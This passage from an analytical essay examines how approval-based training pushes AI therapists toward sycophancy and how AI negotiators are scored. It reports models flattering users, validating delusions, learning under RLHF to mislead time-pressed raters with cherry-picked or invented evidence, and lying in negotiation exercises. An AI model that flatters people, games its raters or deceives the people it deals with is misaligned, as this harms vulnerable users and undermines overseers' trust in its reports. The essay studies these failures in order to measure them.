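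If the published gap between 32.8% and 51.7% were real, such a trial would need only about 100 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the company had split all 8,920 users evenly and recorded their outcomes, it could have detected a difference as small as about three percentage points.

Limbic might reasonably object to giving people in distress a version that it believes is less safe. It could instead give everyone the full app and invite a randomly chosen half to structured sessions. Suppose the invitations raise the share of people who complete these sessions from 30% to 50%, and the recovery rate rises from 40% to 42%. Completion rose by 20 percentage points and recovery by 2, so the sessions helped about one in ten of the additional people who completed them. This estimate is valid only if the invitations don't affect recovery in any other way, such as by making people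 feel cared for.

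## How approval can reward flattery and persuasion

Among human therapists, higher ratings are associated with slightly better recovery, but those therapists had not been trained to please raters. Developers train language models on people's approval, and researchers then ask for approval again when they compare the models with practitioners. A model may therefore score well mainly because it learned in training what raters like.

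### Choosing the best-rated reply

Suppose a developer has a model write 16 replies to the same client and keeps the one that a rater likes best. Each rating is a sum of three parts:

rating = competence + appeal + noise

Competence here means whatever in the reply helps the client, and appeal means everything else that makes the rater like the reply, such as flattery, confidence or length. Suppose the three parts vary independently from reply to reply, with standard deviations of 1, 2 and 1, so replies differ twice as much in appeal as in competence.

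The variances add up to 1 + 4 + 1 = 6, so the ratings have a standard deviation of √6, or about 2.45. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, which puts the winning reply about 4.3 points above average. Each part contributes to this lead in proportion to its variance. Competence accounts for a sixth of the lead, or 0.7 points, appeal for two thirds, or 2.9 points, and luck for the remaining 0.7.

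The developer still gains something, since the winning reply is 0.72 points more competent than the average reply. A rater who could see competence alone would have gained 1.77 points. Adding more raters with the same tastes hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would raise the gain to only 0.79 points.

The result is worse if appealing replies tend to be less competent. A client may enjoy hearing that a quarrel was entirely the spouse's fault, and learn more from a question about who raised their voice first. If competence and appeal have a correlation of ρ, the expected gain in competence is

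1.77 × (1 + 2ρ) / √(6 + 4ρ)

| Correlation between competence and appeal | Gain in rating | Gain in competence | Gain in appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| 0 | 4.3 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| −0.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 2.6 |
| −0.8 | 3.0 | −0.6 | 2.5 |

At a correlation of −0.5, the best-rated reply is no more competent than one picked at random, and with a stronger negative correlation it is less competent. The developer sees only the rating, which goes up in every row.

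### How training repeats the choice

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of replies, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The language model then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The developer repeats this many times, each time starting from the latest version of the language model.

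If each round were equivalent to keeping the best of 16 replies, and the next round's replies varied as much as before around the new average, five rounds would add 3.6 points of competence and 14.4 of appeal. Real training can differ from this because developers limit how far a model can drift from its starting point, and a trait may stop improving. If competence stops improving first, because noticing what a client is avoiding is harder than praising them for sharing, later rounds will mostly increase appeal.

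Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the same argument for language models in general. In their idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(β × reward) and rescales the results to add up to 1, where β is the strength of the training. When β is small, the change in how often a trait appears is approximately

β × covariance(trait, reward)

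with the covariance taken over the replies the model gave before training. A trait that goes with higher rewards becomes more common, whether or not anyone wanted it to. In the 16-reply example, the covariance between competence and the rating is 1 + 2ρ, which is why the gain disappears at −0.5.

The change also depends on how often the model already shows the trait. Suppose half of a model's replies endorse a client's mistaken belief, and those replies earn one point more than the others. With β at 1, training raises their share from 50% to 73%. If only 1% of the replies endorse the belief at the start, the same training raises that to 2.7%. Biased raters are therefore a much smaller risk for a developer whose starting model rarely flatters people.

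Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsing replies scored higher on average on 30 to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring reply increased agreement with the user's mistakes on those questions and reduced it on the others. So training on approval can also make a model more truthful if raters reward correction. That condition is less certain to hold in therapy, because a client's account of a marriage is harder to check than a trivia answer.

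### What raters prefer

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or praise people more than the facts warrant. The standard early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), tested five AI assistants. When a user responded to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

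To find out whether human raters had encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4 to label 23 features in 15,000 pairs of replies that people had already compared. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred. But the effect was modest, since no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

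Another experiment compared replies that persuasively endorsed each of 266 common misconceptions with replies that corrected it. Crowd workers mostly preferred a helpful correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The model that scored replies during the training of Claude 2 scored the endorsement higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained the user's mistake, the model scored the endorsement higher far less often, though still 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Some of the apparent preference for flattery may therefore come from the model giving curt replies low scores.

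Agreement is also the right response when the user is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore first labelled the user's claims, for example as valid, contested or invalid. They then checked how often people had preferred the more agreeable of two replies in three large collections of human comparisons. Each margin in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred reply was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

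| Collection | Overall margin | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowd workers) | 10.6 | 14.5 | 3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (real users) | 8.6 | 14.2 | 23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 1.5 | 4.1 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who did the work at Meta, conclude that people's preference for agreement is weak and often appropriate. That seems right about the averages, but the last column is the most relevant to therapy, because clients often bring a disputable view of someone else's behaviour. In that column, Chatbot Arena users strongly preferred to hear that they were right. Repeated training can also turn a small preference into a large change in a model.

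To explain why the collections might differ, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate replies to their own messages reward agreement more than independent raters do, partly because they share the mistake. Chatbot Arena fits this conjecture, since its users judge replies to their own prompts. This is weak evidence because the collections differ in many other ways, but if the conjecture is right, it is a reason to worry more about clients' ratings than about supervisors'.

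### Training that misleads the rater

Raters can also approve of a reply because it persuades them of something false. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied this on tasks that have correct answers, so that approval could be compared with the truth. The model either answered a question about a passage of several thousand words and argued for its answer, or wrote a program. Paid raters had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, without knowing whether it came from the model before or after training.

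For the reading task, the researchers trained one model on judgments of similar answers and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, they rewarded passing two simple tests, because raters in a pilot had mostly relied on simple tests of their own.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
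| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct answers barely changed. In the first row, raters ended up less accurate than chance. They earned more for correct judgments, so carelessness is unlikely to explain this. The trained models learned to cherry-pick evidence from the passage or invent it, and to write programs that were harder to read and avoided the errors people usually check for.

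These were small models, and raters with more time would probably have caught many of the errors. But supervisors who rate therapy sessions are short of time too, and they have no answer key. Wen and colleagues could measure how badly their raters did only because the tasks had known answers. In therapy, the same training would raise scores, and supervisors would see no sign that anything was wrong.

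### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout finished on 25 April and the company began to reverse it on 28 April. Besides praising people, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

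OpenAI had made several changes at once, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In an early assessment, it said the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement quoted by Willison (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good and a small trial suggested that users liked the new model, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the model based on the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. None of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025) that the company's written guidelines had an entire section against it.

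This is the clearest public case of approval misleading a developer about a product that people used for personal advice. It is weaker evidence that experts' hunches are reliable, since the testers may have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. Still, a company that measures approval precisely but records experts' unease only informally will struggle to give that unease enough weight.

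### Advice that people like

People can like flattering advice even when it makes them worse at handling a conflict. The best-known evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026; preprint 2025). The study used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but eleven AI models affirmed their behaviour in 51% of cases on average.

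In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the affirming AI rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends than those who talked to the disapproving one. They also rated its replies higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. Ranking the two AIs by user ratings would therefore have favoured the one that left people less willing to make amends.

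Some of these people may have been right about their conflicts, in which case the affirming AI gave them good advice. That objection doesn't apply to the two experiments in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in disputes where the forum had judged the author to be in the wrong, and the results were in the same direction. An objection that is harder to answer is that the experiments compared flattery with disapproval, so they can't show how much of the difference came from each.

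*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared sycophantic AI with a neutral AI that presented several perspectives without taking sides. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore come from disapproval making people more self-critical.

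Ibrahim and colleagues then followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those in the AI groups had a conversation every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI. People who talked to the sycophantic AI felt better after each conversation and found it more helpful. Despite this, by the end they were less satisfied with their real social lives than people who talked to the neutral AI (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small (d = 0.20), and they spent no less time with other people.

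A separate experiment suggests that people recognize what each AI offers. When 500 people tried all three AIs without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. In another experiment, participants rated the sycophantic AI well above the neutral one for emotional support but about the same for practical advice and new perspectives. A question about overall satisfaction would not have shown that difference.

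### Flattery in mental-health conversations

The newest measurements suggest that sycophancy depends heavily on the subject. In spring 2026 Anthropic used an automatic classifier to check conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. The classifier detected sycophantic behaviour in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic also reports that the rate in relationship guidance halved between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company was evaluating its own product, but the decline suggests that developers can reduce sycophancy when they measure it.

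*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations that a classifier had flagged because Anthropic's Claude might be distorting the user's beliefs or taking over their decisions. Users gave these potentially harmful conversations a higher share of thumbs-up clicks than the average conversation. Such cases were rare, and some of the users may have sincerely wanted to hand over a decision.

The same comforting reply can be much more dangerous to one client than to another. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compared conversations with distressed users to matched ones in which the user also had delusions. Among open-source models, 28 to 38% of emotionally validating replies to distressed users were unsafe. With delusional users it was 73 to 81%, because comforting replies usually also confirmed the delusion or helped the user act on it. A rater who scores empathy from a single reply could easily give both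 conversations the same mark.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed real conversations of people whose delusions had grown as they talked to a chatbot. In 37.5% of its messages, the chatbot told them that they or their ideas were of great significance. The researchers studied people who had already come to harm, so this figure is not an estimate for ordinary users. They also counted reflective summaries, which made up 36.3% of messages, as sycophantic. But therapists routinely summarise what clients say, and the CTRS credits them for it. A summary is a problem when it makes a false belief sound better founded than it did in the client's own words.

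Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a description of the user before the user's message raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. A therapy chatbot that stores information about its clients between sessions may therefore be more sycophantic than the same model in a single-session experiment.

Experienced clinicians do notice some of this. In *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (2026), they reviewed models' attempts to repair a *rupture*, a strain in the relationship between client and therapist. The replies often included the right elements, such as acknowledgement and next steps, but clinicians found the validation too quick or too general, and one said that it "might be really off".

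LLM judges may give approval more easily. *When Clients Stop Following* (2026) tested 19 AI counsellors with simulated clients, some of whom resisted the counselling. When clients resisted, a measure of their mood appeared to improve, but only because the conversation touched on fewer painful subjects. The LLM judge rated fluent avoidance higher than working through the resistance, much as a client might after a comfortable session.

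### Student ratings of teachers

Universities face a similar problem when students rate their teachers, but they can check the ratings against what the students learned. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Scott Carrell and James West, 2010) studied more than 10,000 students at the United States Air Force Academy. The academy assigns students to professors at random and gives everyone in a course the same exam, so differences in results between professors' classes are unlikely to come from differences between the students or from generous marking.

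Students of highly rated professors tended to do well in that professor's course but worse in later courses that built on it. One explanation is that some professors taught what the exam required, while others taught a deeper understanding that took more effort and only became useful later. Students filling in an evaluation at the end of term can't yet tell which kind of teaching they received, just as a therapy client can't tell from one pleasant session whether the therapy will help in the long run.

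Michela Braga, Marco Paccagnella and Michele Pellizzari (2014) also found a negative correlation between ratings and later performance at Bocconi University in Milan, another institution that randomly assigned students to teachers. The ratings also varied with the weather. Bob Uttl and colleagues (2017) pooled studies in which different teachers taught sections of the same course, and found essentially no relation between ratings and learning. This is the case in the third row of the selection model's table, so a university that promoted its best-rated teachers would get more appealing teaching but no more learning.

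The parallel between teaching and therapy is limited. Therapists don't give grades, so they can't win approval by marking generously, and clients' ratings of their relationship with a human therapist predict recovery. But the teaching studies show that people can sincerely value an experience and misjudge what it did for them, even when nobody has optimised the teacher for approval.

### Warmth is part of the job

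Warmth and persuasiveness are at least partly competence in these jobs, so removing everything appealing from the score would also be a mistake. Clients need to trust a therapist before they will talk about what frightens them, and the alliance between therapist and client predicts outcomes better than rated competence does. Diplomats need to be able to persuade people to do their job well.

To show how much this matters, we can split appeal in the selection model into two independent parts with equal variance: warmth that helps the client and useless flattery. The developer should now want competence plus warmth. The table gives the expected gain in that sum when the developer picks the best-rated of 16 replies, with the same rating noise as before.

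| What the rating rewards | Gain in what helps the client |
|---|---|
| Competence, warmth and flattery | 2.2 |
| Competence only | 1.2 |
| Competence and warmth | 2.6 |

In this model, removing all appeal from the score makes the score worse unless under about a fifth of the variance in appeal is useful. This is a strong argument against scoring therapists on technique alone. The argument is weaker for a heavily trained AI, because repeated training will shrink the useful share if flattery is easier to increase than real warmth.

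Warmth and flattery can be partly separated. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of a reply independently of whether it endorsed the person's behaviour. A warm, human-like tone had no detectable effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, but endorsement had a large effect. So it should be possible to reward a kind tone without rewarding agreement. Developers may find this harder than raters do, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite research in which training models to be warm made them less accurate and more sycophantic.

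When assessing persuasion, it helps to ask whom the practitioner is supposed to persuade. A mediator has to win over the two delegations, so their change of position is part of the result, although anyone scoring a negotiation exercise must also decide how to treat deception. Persuading the rater that the mediation went well is not part of the job. Briefing notes are a harder case, because the minister whom a note must convince is often also the person who judges it.

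### Scoring whether the client was suitably challenged

The most direct remedy is to score what flattery leaves out, such as challenging a client's beliefs. Herbener told Dolan that assessing chatbots may require new methods that account for sycophancy, because therapists often need to challenge those beliefs to bring about change. The chatbot in that study scored best on empathy and validation, which would be easiest for a sycophantic model to produce.

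Suppose a client says her sister didn't ring on her birthday because the sister despises her. One therapist replies that this is cruel and that the client deserves better. Another says it must have hurt, and asks whether the sister has forgotten before. Both replies are warm, but only the second lets the client discover she may be wrong. To score such replies, one rater could read only the client's words and decide whether the therapist should respond with acceptance, a question or a correction. A second rater could then judge whether the therapist's reply fits that decision.

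Bhattacharjee and colleagues' automatic grader works similarly. It labels the claim, places the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and flags agreement only where the claim needed correcting. It matched experts' verdicts on 92.9% of 99 test cases. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) instead uses human graders, four professional counsellors who score AI counsellors from 0 to 3 on whether they turn a client's resistance into progress.

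The score has to penalise needless challenge too, or a developer could score well by making the model contradict everyone. A client who says that her partner hits her doesn't need to consider other interpretations. One measure in *TrustMH-Bench* (2026), a test of AI models for mental health, is the rate at which a model rejects problematic actions. That is reasonable for statements chosen because they are harmful, but it would be misleading for ordinary clients, who are often right.

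Separate scores also reveal trade-offs that a single preference score hides. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026), a specially trained model beat its original version in almost every comparison on overall preference, but in only about 54% of comparisons on safety. A clinic that saw only the overall preference would think the new model was better in every respect.

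The wording of a rubric can encourage flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with rubrics that stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 training steps, its rate of inappropriate agreement was about three percentage points higher than that of versions trained with rubrics that played those values down. They deliberately chose values likely to have this effect, so the result doesn't show that a typical therapy rubric would encourage flattery.

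### Later ratings and better-informed raters

Asking clients to rate a session again after a month allows time for its pleasure to fade and its consequences to appear. If the delay halved appeal's influence on the rating, picking the best of 16 would raise competence by 1.0 points instead of 0.7. The teaching studies support waiting, because later courses showed what end-of-term evaluations had missed.

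However, the questions researchers ask matter. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study, people felt more understood by the sycophantic AI as time went on, so asking them later how much they liked it would have made it look even better. The drawback appeared when the researchers asked how satisfied people were with other people. Researchers following up on therapy should likewise ask whether the client has spoken to the sister, and how it went, before asking about the therapist.

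Raters can also judge better if they know facts that the speaker lacked. Researchers could hire an actor to play a client who drinks heavily and mentions it only if asked, and tell the raters about the drinking. The raters would then be much less impressed by a reply that praises the client's healthy routine. For real clients, a partner's account of a quarrel the client described might provide such facts, if both people agreed to share it.

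This remedy can easily be unfair, because a rater who knows about the drinking may blame a therapist for missing something that no reasonable person would have suspected after ten minutes. It is fairer to judge whether the therapist asked about the things a careful colleague would have. Researchers also have to give raters the same facts about the AI's sessions as about the therapists'.

Warning raters about flattery is cheaper but probably not enough. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) interviewed people who used language models for emotional support, and some could describe the pattern clearly but still felt drawn in by it. Independent raters are a better safeguard because the flattery is not directed at them, but Sharma and colleagues' crowd workers were independent and still sometimes preferred the persuasive falsehood.

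### Critics and controls for style

Another way to help raters is to have a critic argue the other side. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had two models defend opposite answers to questions about a passage that the human judges couldn't read. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Debate worked because each side had a reason to expose the other's errors and could quote the passage as evidence.

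In therapy, a critic could point out that the client twice mentioned not eating and that the therapist changed the subject both times, which raters can check in the transcript. But raters can't check much of what a critic might say, such as that a silence was cold or that a question came too early, and a skilled critic could probably make a good session look negligent. Researchers could measure this danger by giving raters critiques of sessions with a serious planted fault and of sessions that experienced supervisors consider sound. A useful critic should lower the scores of the faulty sessions much more than those of the sound ones.

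Length and style are easier to deal with, because researchers can count them. In a pairwise comparison, they can add a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

ln(odds that A beats B) = *a* − *b* + *c* × (length of A − length of B)

The data determine *c*, the advantage of extra length, and comparing the strengths *a* and *b* then gives an estimate of who would win if the replies were equally long. Since 2024, Chatbot Arena has published rankings with a similar correction for length and for formatting such as headings and lists. The correction seems worth making, because the lawyers preferred longer documents and the graders in GDPval liked attractive layouts.

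If good therapists write longer replies because they respond to more of what the client said, the correction also removes some of their skill from the score. It doesn't address flattery, the most important problem, because a flattering reply can be short and unformatted, such as "You are right to be furious."

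## Negotiation exercises with known payoffs

Researchers can score one part of diplomacy, negotiation, without relying on raters' opinions. Negotiation teachers use role-play exercises, and the person who writes an exercise can decide in advance what each possible agreement is worth to each side.

Each participant gets private instructions that describe a role, a table of points for the terms of an agreement, and a *fallback*, the number of points the participant receives if talks fail. (Negotiators call it a BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement".) When the talks end, anyone can use the tables to add up each participant's points. Real diplomacy has no such tables. A minister may give up a fishing quota in return for a defence guarantee, but nobody knows how much quota the guarantee was worth.

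### Creating value and claiming it

Suppose an island state and a mainland state are negotiating how to divide the fish and gas in a shared stretch of sea. The island gets 80 points for all the fish and 20 for all the gas, while the mainland gets 20 for all the fish and 80 for all the gas. A share of a resource earns the same share of its points. If talks fail, the island gets 40 points and the mainland gets 20. Each side's gain is its points from the deal minus the points it would get if talks failed, and the *total pie* is the sum of the two gains.

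| Agreement | Island's points (gain) | Mainland's points (gain) | Total pie | Island's share of the pie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each takes half of both | 50 (10) | 50 (30) | 40 | 25% |
| Island takes all the fish, mainland all the gas | 80 (40) | 80 (60) | 100 | 40% |
| Island takes three quarters of the fish and half the gas | 70 (30) | 45 (25) | 55 | 55% |
| Island takes all the fish and half the gas | 90 (50) | 40 (20) | 70 | 71% |

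Both sides score 30 points more if they trade than if they split each resource evenly, even though the even split looks fair. Negotiators who find that trade *create* value, because they raise their combined score from 40 to 100, the most that these tables allow. The share of the combined score that each side gets is the value it *claims*.

The two can conflict. In the last row, the island gets ten points more than in the trade, but the mainland gets 40 fewer. A score based only on the island's points would rank this outcome above the trade. A score based on the island's share can be even worse, because in the third row the island has a larger share than in the trade but gains less.

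Adding the two gains together also assumes that a point is worth the same to both sides. Doubling every number in the mainland's table would not change what the mainland wants, but it would cut the island's share of the best deal from 40% to 25%. A buyer and seller can both count in dollars, but two governments have no common unit, so for them it is safer to ask whether another agreement would have left both better off.

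People often miss such agreements. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026), 344 people negotiated the sale of a web domain in pairs. For some pairs, a language model then interviewed each party in confidence and proposed a revised deal, which replaced the original only if both accepted, as they did 87% of the time. The model acted as a mediator and did not negotiate on behalf of either side.

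### PieArena

The most detailed comparison of AI and human negotiators on such exercises is *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which adapts cases from MBA negotiation courses. In two cases, the negotiators discuss a job offer, covering salary and other terms such as start date, location and holidays. In a licensing case, an inventor and a firm disagree about whether a regulator will approve an invention, so a bonus payable on approval is worth more to the inventor than the firm expects it to cost. Two other cases are about price alone. The negotiators exchange written messages for up to six rounds.

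In another exercise, no deal is possible because the buyer insists on complete freedom to use a site and the seller will sell only if its present use continues. Zhu and colleagues used this exercise to screen models. Of the 232 that worked reliably enough to test, 149 correctly walked away in all six attempts. Further screening and the addition of newer models left 13 for the main experiments.

Each of the 13 negotiated against every other model in both roles. To rank them, the researchers adapted the Bradley-Terry model, which normally uses only wins and losses, to the share of the pie:

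expected share of A = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*)

*x* = skill of A − skill of B + advantage of A's role + effect of speaking order

The model also allows for results varying more in some cases than in others. Between equal opponents, a share in one of the job cases typically varies by about 27 percentage points either way, twice as much as in a price case.

Roles can be very unequal. In Service Quote, where a homeowner haggles with a contractor, the estimated role advantage was 0.47, enough to give one side 62% of the pie against an equally skilled opponent. The skill gap between the best model overall (GPT-5) and the worst (ERNIE 4.5) was 0.58, equivalent to a 64% to 36% split. A ranking that ignored roles could therefore rate a model as skilled because it had the better role. Correcting for roles and speaking order reduced the squared error of the statistical model's predictions by 16%, but they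 were still off by 14 percentage points on average. The remaining error is a reason to play many games before ranking any negotiator.

### The students

The human negotiators were students at the end of a negotiation course at an elite American business school, about half of them on MBA programmes. They earned course credit, received individual feedback and could win $200 in a lottery. In SnyderMed, a job case, 23 pairs of students negotiated with each other, and AI models negotiated with copies of themselves. In the other two cases, students negotiated with GPT-5, which sometimes had an aid that made it privately summarise the offers so far, infer the other side's priorities and write a plan before each message.

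| Case | Measure | Students | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnyderMed, without the aid | Average pie, as a share of the maximum | 87% | 96% |
| Main Street, without the aid | Share of the pie | 42% | 58% |
| Main Street, with the aid | Share of the pie | 38% | 62% |
| Hire Talent, with the aid | Share of the pie | 54% | 46% |

In SnyderMed, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 created significantly more value than the students, and six other models created significantly less. With the aid, five models did better than the students and none did significantly worse.

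These averages overstate the effect of the aid because they include only runs that ended in a verified agreement. Without the aid, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a verified agreement in all 20 runs and averaged 75% of the maximum pie. With the aid, it averaged 86% but reached a verified agreement in only 12 of 20 runs. If the other eight count as zero, its average falls to 52%. Some of those eight may have failed because the final paperwork didn't match, but it is also a serious problem if a negotiator's partners can't tell what they agreed to.

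The strongest evidence that GPT-5 beats trained people comes from Main Street, an exercise about the sale of a small property. The two sides had $200,000 to divide, and GPT-5 took 60% of it across both conditions. But GPT-5 was always the buyer and the students always the sellers. If buyers there have an advantage as large as the one in Service Quote, a buyer only as skilled as the students would have taken 62%. Swapping the roles for half the students would have shown whether GPT-5's larger share came from skill or from its role.

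The researchers did vary the roles in Hire Talent, a seven-issue job negotiation, and gave the students targeted coaching just before it. The 95% interval for the students' share was 45% to 63%, so their lead could easily be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues rightly conclude only that there is no evidence of a medium or larger difference. Both analyses also left out the few sessions without a deal, so collapsed talks did not lower a hard bargainer's results.

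### Lies, instructions and reputation

Zhu and colleagues also had an LLM judge count the models' lies by comparing each message with the speaker's private instructions. Lies include inventing a rival offer but not refusing to reveal one's fallback. Gemini 3 Pro averaged about 40 lies per 100 messages across the three cases that models played against one another, and Grok 4 averaged about 11. Most models lied more when they haggled over price, and o4-mini told 47 lies per 100 messages there, compared with 6 in the other cases. Buyers and sellers can easily invent costs and deadlines that nobody can check.

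The judge's counts had a correlation of 0.76 with the average of two human annotators' counts, and the two annotators' counts had a correlation of 0.64 with each other. The judge's counts are usable, but some of the "lies" may be improvisation. A participant who mentions a boss who is not in the instructions could be cheating or just playing the part.

To test instruction-following, the researchers checked whether models reported the final deal in the required format. Claude Opus 4.5 did so only 68% of the time, mostly because it added explanations to otherwise correct terms. They also checked whether models could calculate their own points from the deal. GPT-5.2 always could, while GPT-4.1 succeeded 5% of the time. Neither ability predicted a larger share of the pie in the cases with several issues, but a ministry would still want to know about GPT-4.1's arithmetic errors before using it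 in tariff negotiations.

Across 3,270 deals, a model that lied one standard deviation more than its opponent took a share of the pie that was 1.9 percentage points larger. This correlation is small, but it counts against using the share as a measure of good diplomacy.

A second LLM judge scored each negotiator's reputation, meaning how suitable they seemed for repeat business, on integrity, reliability, reciprocity, collaboration and conduct. In the cases with several issues, Gemini 3 Pro told the most lies, 48 per 100 messages, but its reputation score was 66 out of 100, close to the top. Grok 3 Mini told the fewest, 3 per 100, and had the lowest score, 57. This is probably because the reputation judge was not given the private instructions. It could detect a contradiction or a rude remark, but it could not have told a smooth, consistent lie from the truth. Its scores may therefore be undeservedly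 high, as a rater's score for a persuasive answer may be.

### TERMS-Bench

When two language models negotiate badly, it is hard to tell which one caused the bad result. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces one of them with a program that haggles over a price by fully known rules. The program has a hidden price limit, degree of urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). It never accepts an offer beyond its limit, and is more likely to accept a good offer or one made near the deadline. If it doesn't accept, it usually moves part of the way from its last price towards its limit. For example, a seller that last asked for 100, has a limit of 60 and concedes a quarter of the distance will ask for 90, give or take some random variation. A language model words the program's moves but can't change them.

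All 13 AI systems played the same 1,800 negotiations. Twelve of them closed at least 95% of the possible deals, but they differed more in how much they gained. Claude Opus 4.6 captured 69% of the range between the two sides' limits, counting failed talks as zero, while Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro closed the most deals but captured 52%. A simple rule that conceded 30% of the remaining distance each time captured 39%, twice as much as GPT-4o mini, an old and small model.

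Because the researchers knew the program's rules, they could calculate a nearly ideal strategy against it and find out why a model fell short. They replayed negotiations after giving the model the correct probabilities for the hidden facts, and again after giving it the facts. GPT-4o mini hardly improved even when it had all the facts, so its weakness was in acting on information. Claude Opus 4.7 gained almost nothing from the probabilities but matched the nearly ideal strategy once it had the facts, so its difficulty was in bargaining when it was uncertain about its opponent. A trainer would treat these two weaknesses differently, but the final price alone would not distinguish them.

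All 13 models also did slightly worse when the program's wording gave accurate clues to its stance. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly words led the models to concede too much. If they are right, this tendency would be a weakness in diplomacy, and it may be related to the sycophancy that is a problem in AI therapists.

This precision requires an artificial opponent, so the ideal strategy is ideal only against this program. The researchers name human studies and negotiations over several issues as important next steps. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) instead compares agents in supply-chain bargaining with a game-theoretic equilibrium, which shows when an agent creates value, gives it to the other side or destroys it by delay. Neither method tests whether an agent can deal with an offended person.

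### The board game Diplomacy

The game Diplomacy adds allies, enemies and broken promises. Seven players each control a European power before the First World War and compete for 34 supply centres. A player wins by controlling 18 of them. Before each move, the players negotiate in private. Then they all reveal their orders at once, and they are free to break their promises.

Meta's Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning program, played 40 online games of Diplomacy against people in 2022. According to *It Takes Two to Negotiate* (2023), the people did not know that one player was an AI. Cicero scored more than twice the human average, and *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) places it in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Later analysis attributed this result mainly to its strategy on the board and less to its skill with words. Another Meta program, Diplodocus,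 played the version without messages, and an expert player quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) said that it "really pushed the skill ceiling". So a program can become excellent at much of Diplomacy without negotiating.

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets ordinary language models play the board game Diplomacy without special training, by describing the board in text and listing the legal moves. The model under test plays France in 20 games that stop in 1925, always against six copies of the same small model. Its score is the number of years it survives plus its supply centres, with a bonus for an early win. Surviving all 25 years with ten centres would score 35. OpenAI's o3 did best in the published ranking with an average of 41.2, and a small Gemma model came last with 29.4.

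To find out what talking contributes, Duffy and colleagues had o3 and Kimi K2 play with and without messages. o3 led by 3.1 points without messages and by only 0.65 with them. They suggest that o3's good relations with other players made it reluctant to take their land. If so, o3 lost points for a virtue, but with so few games the change in the gap could easily be due to chance.

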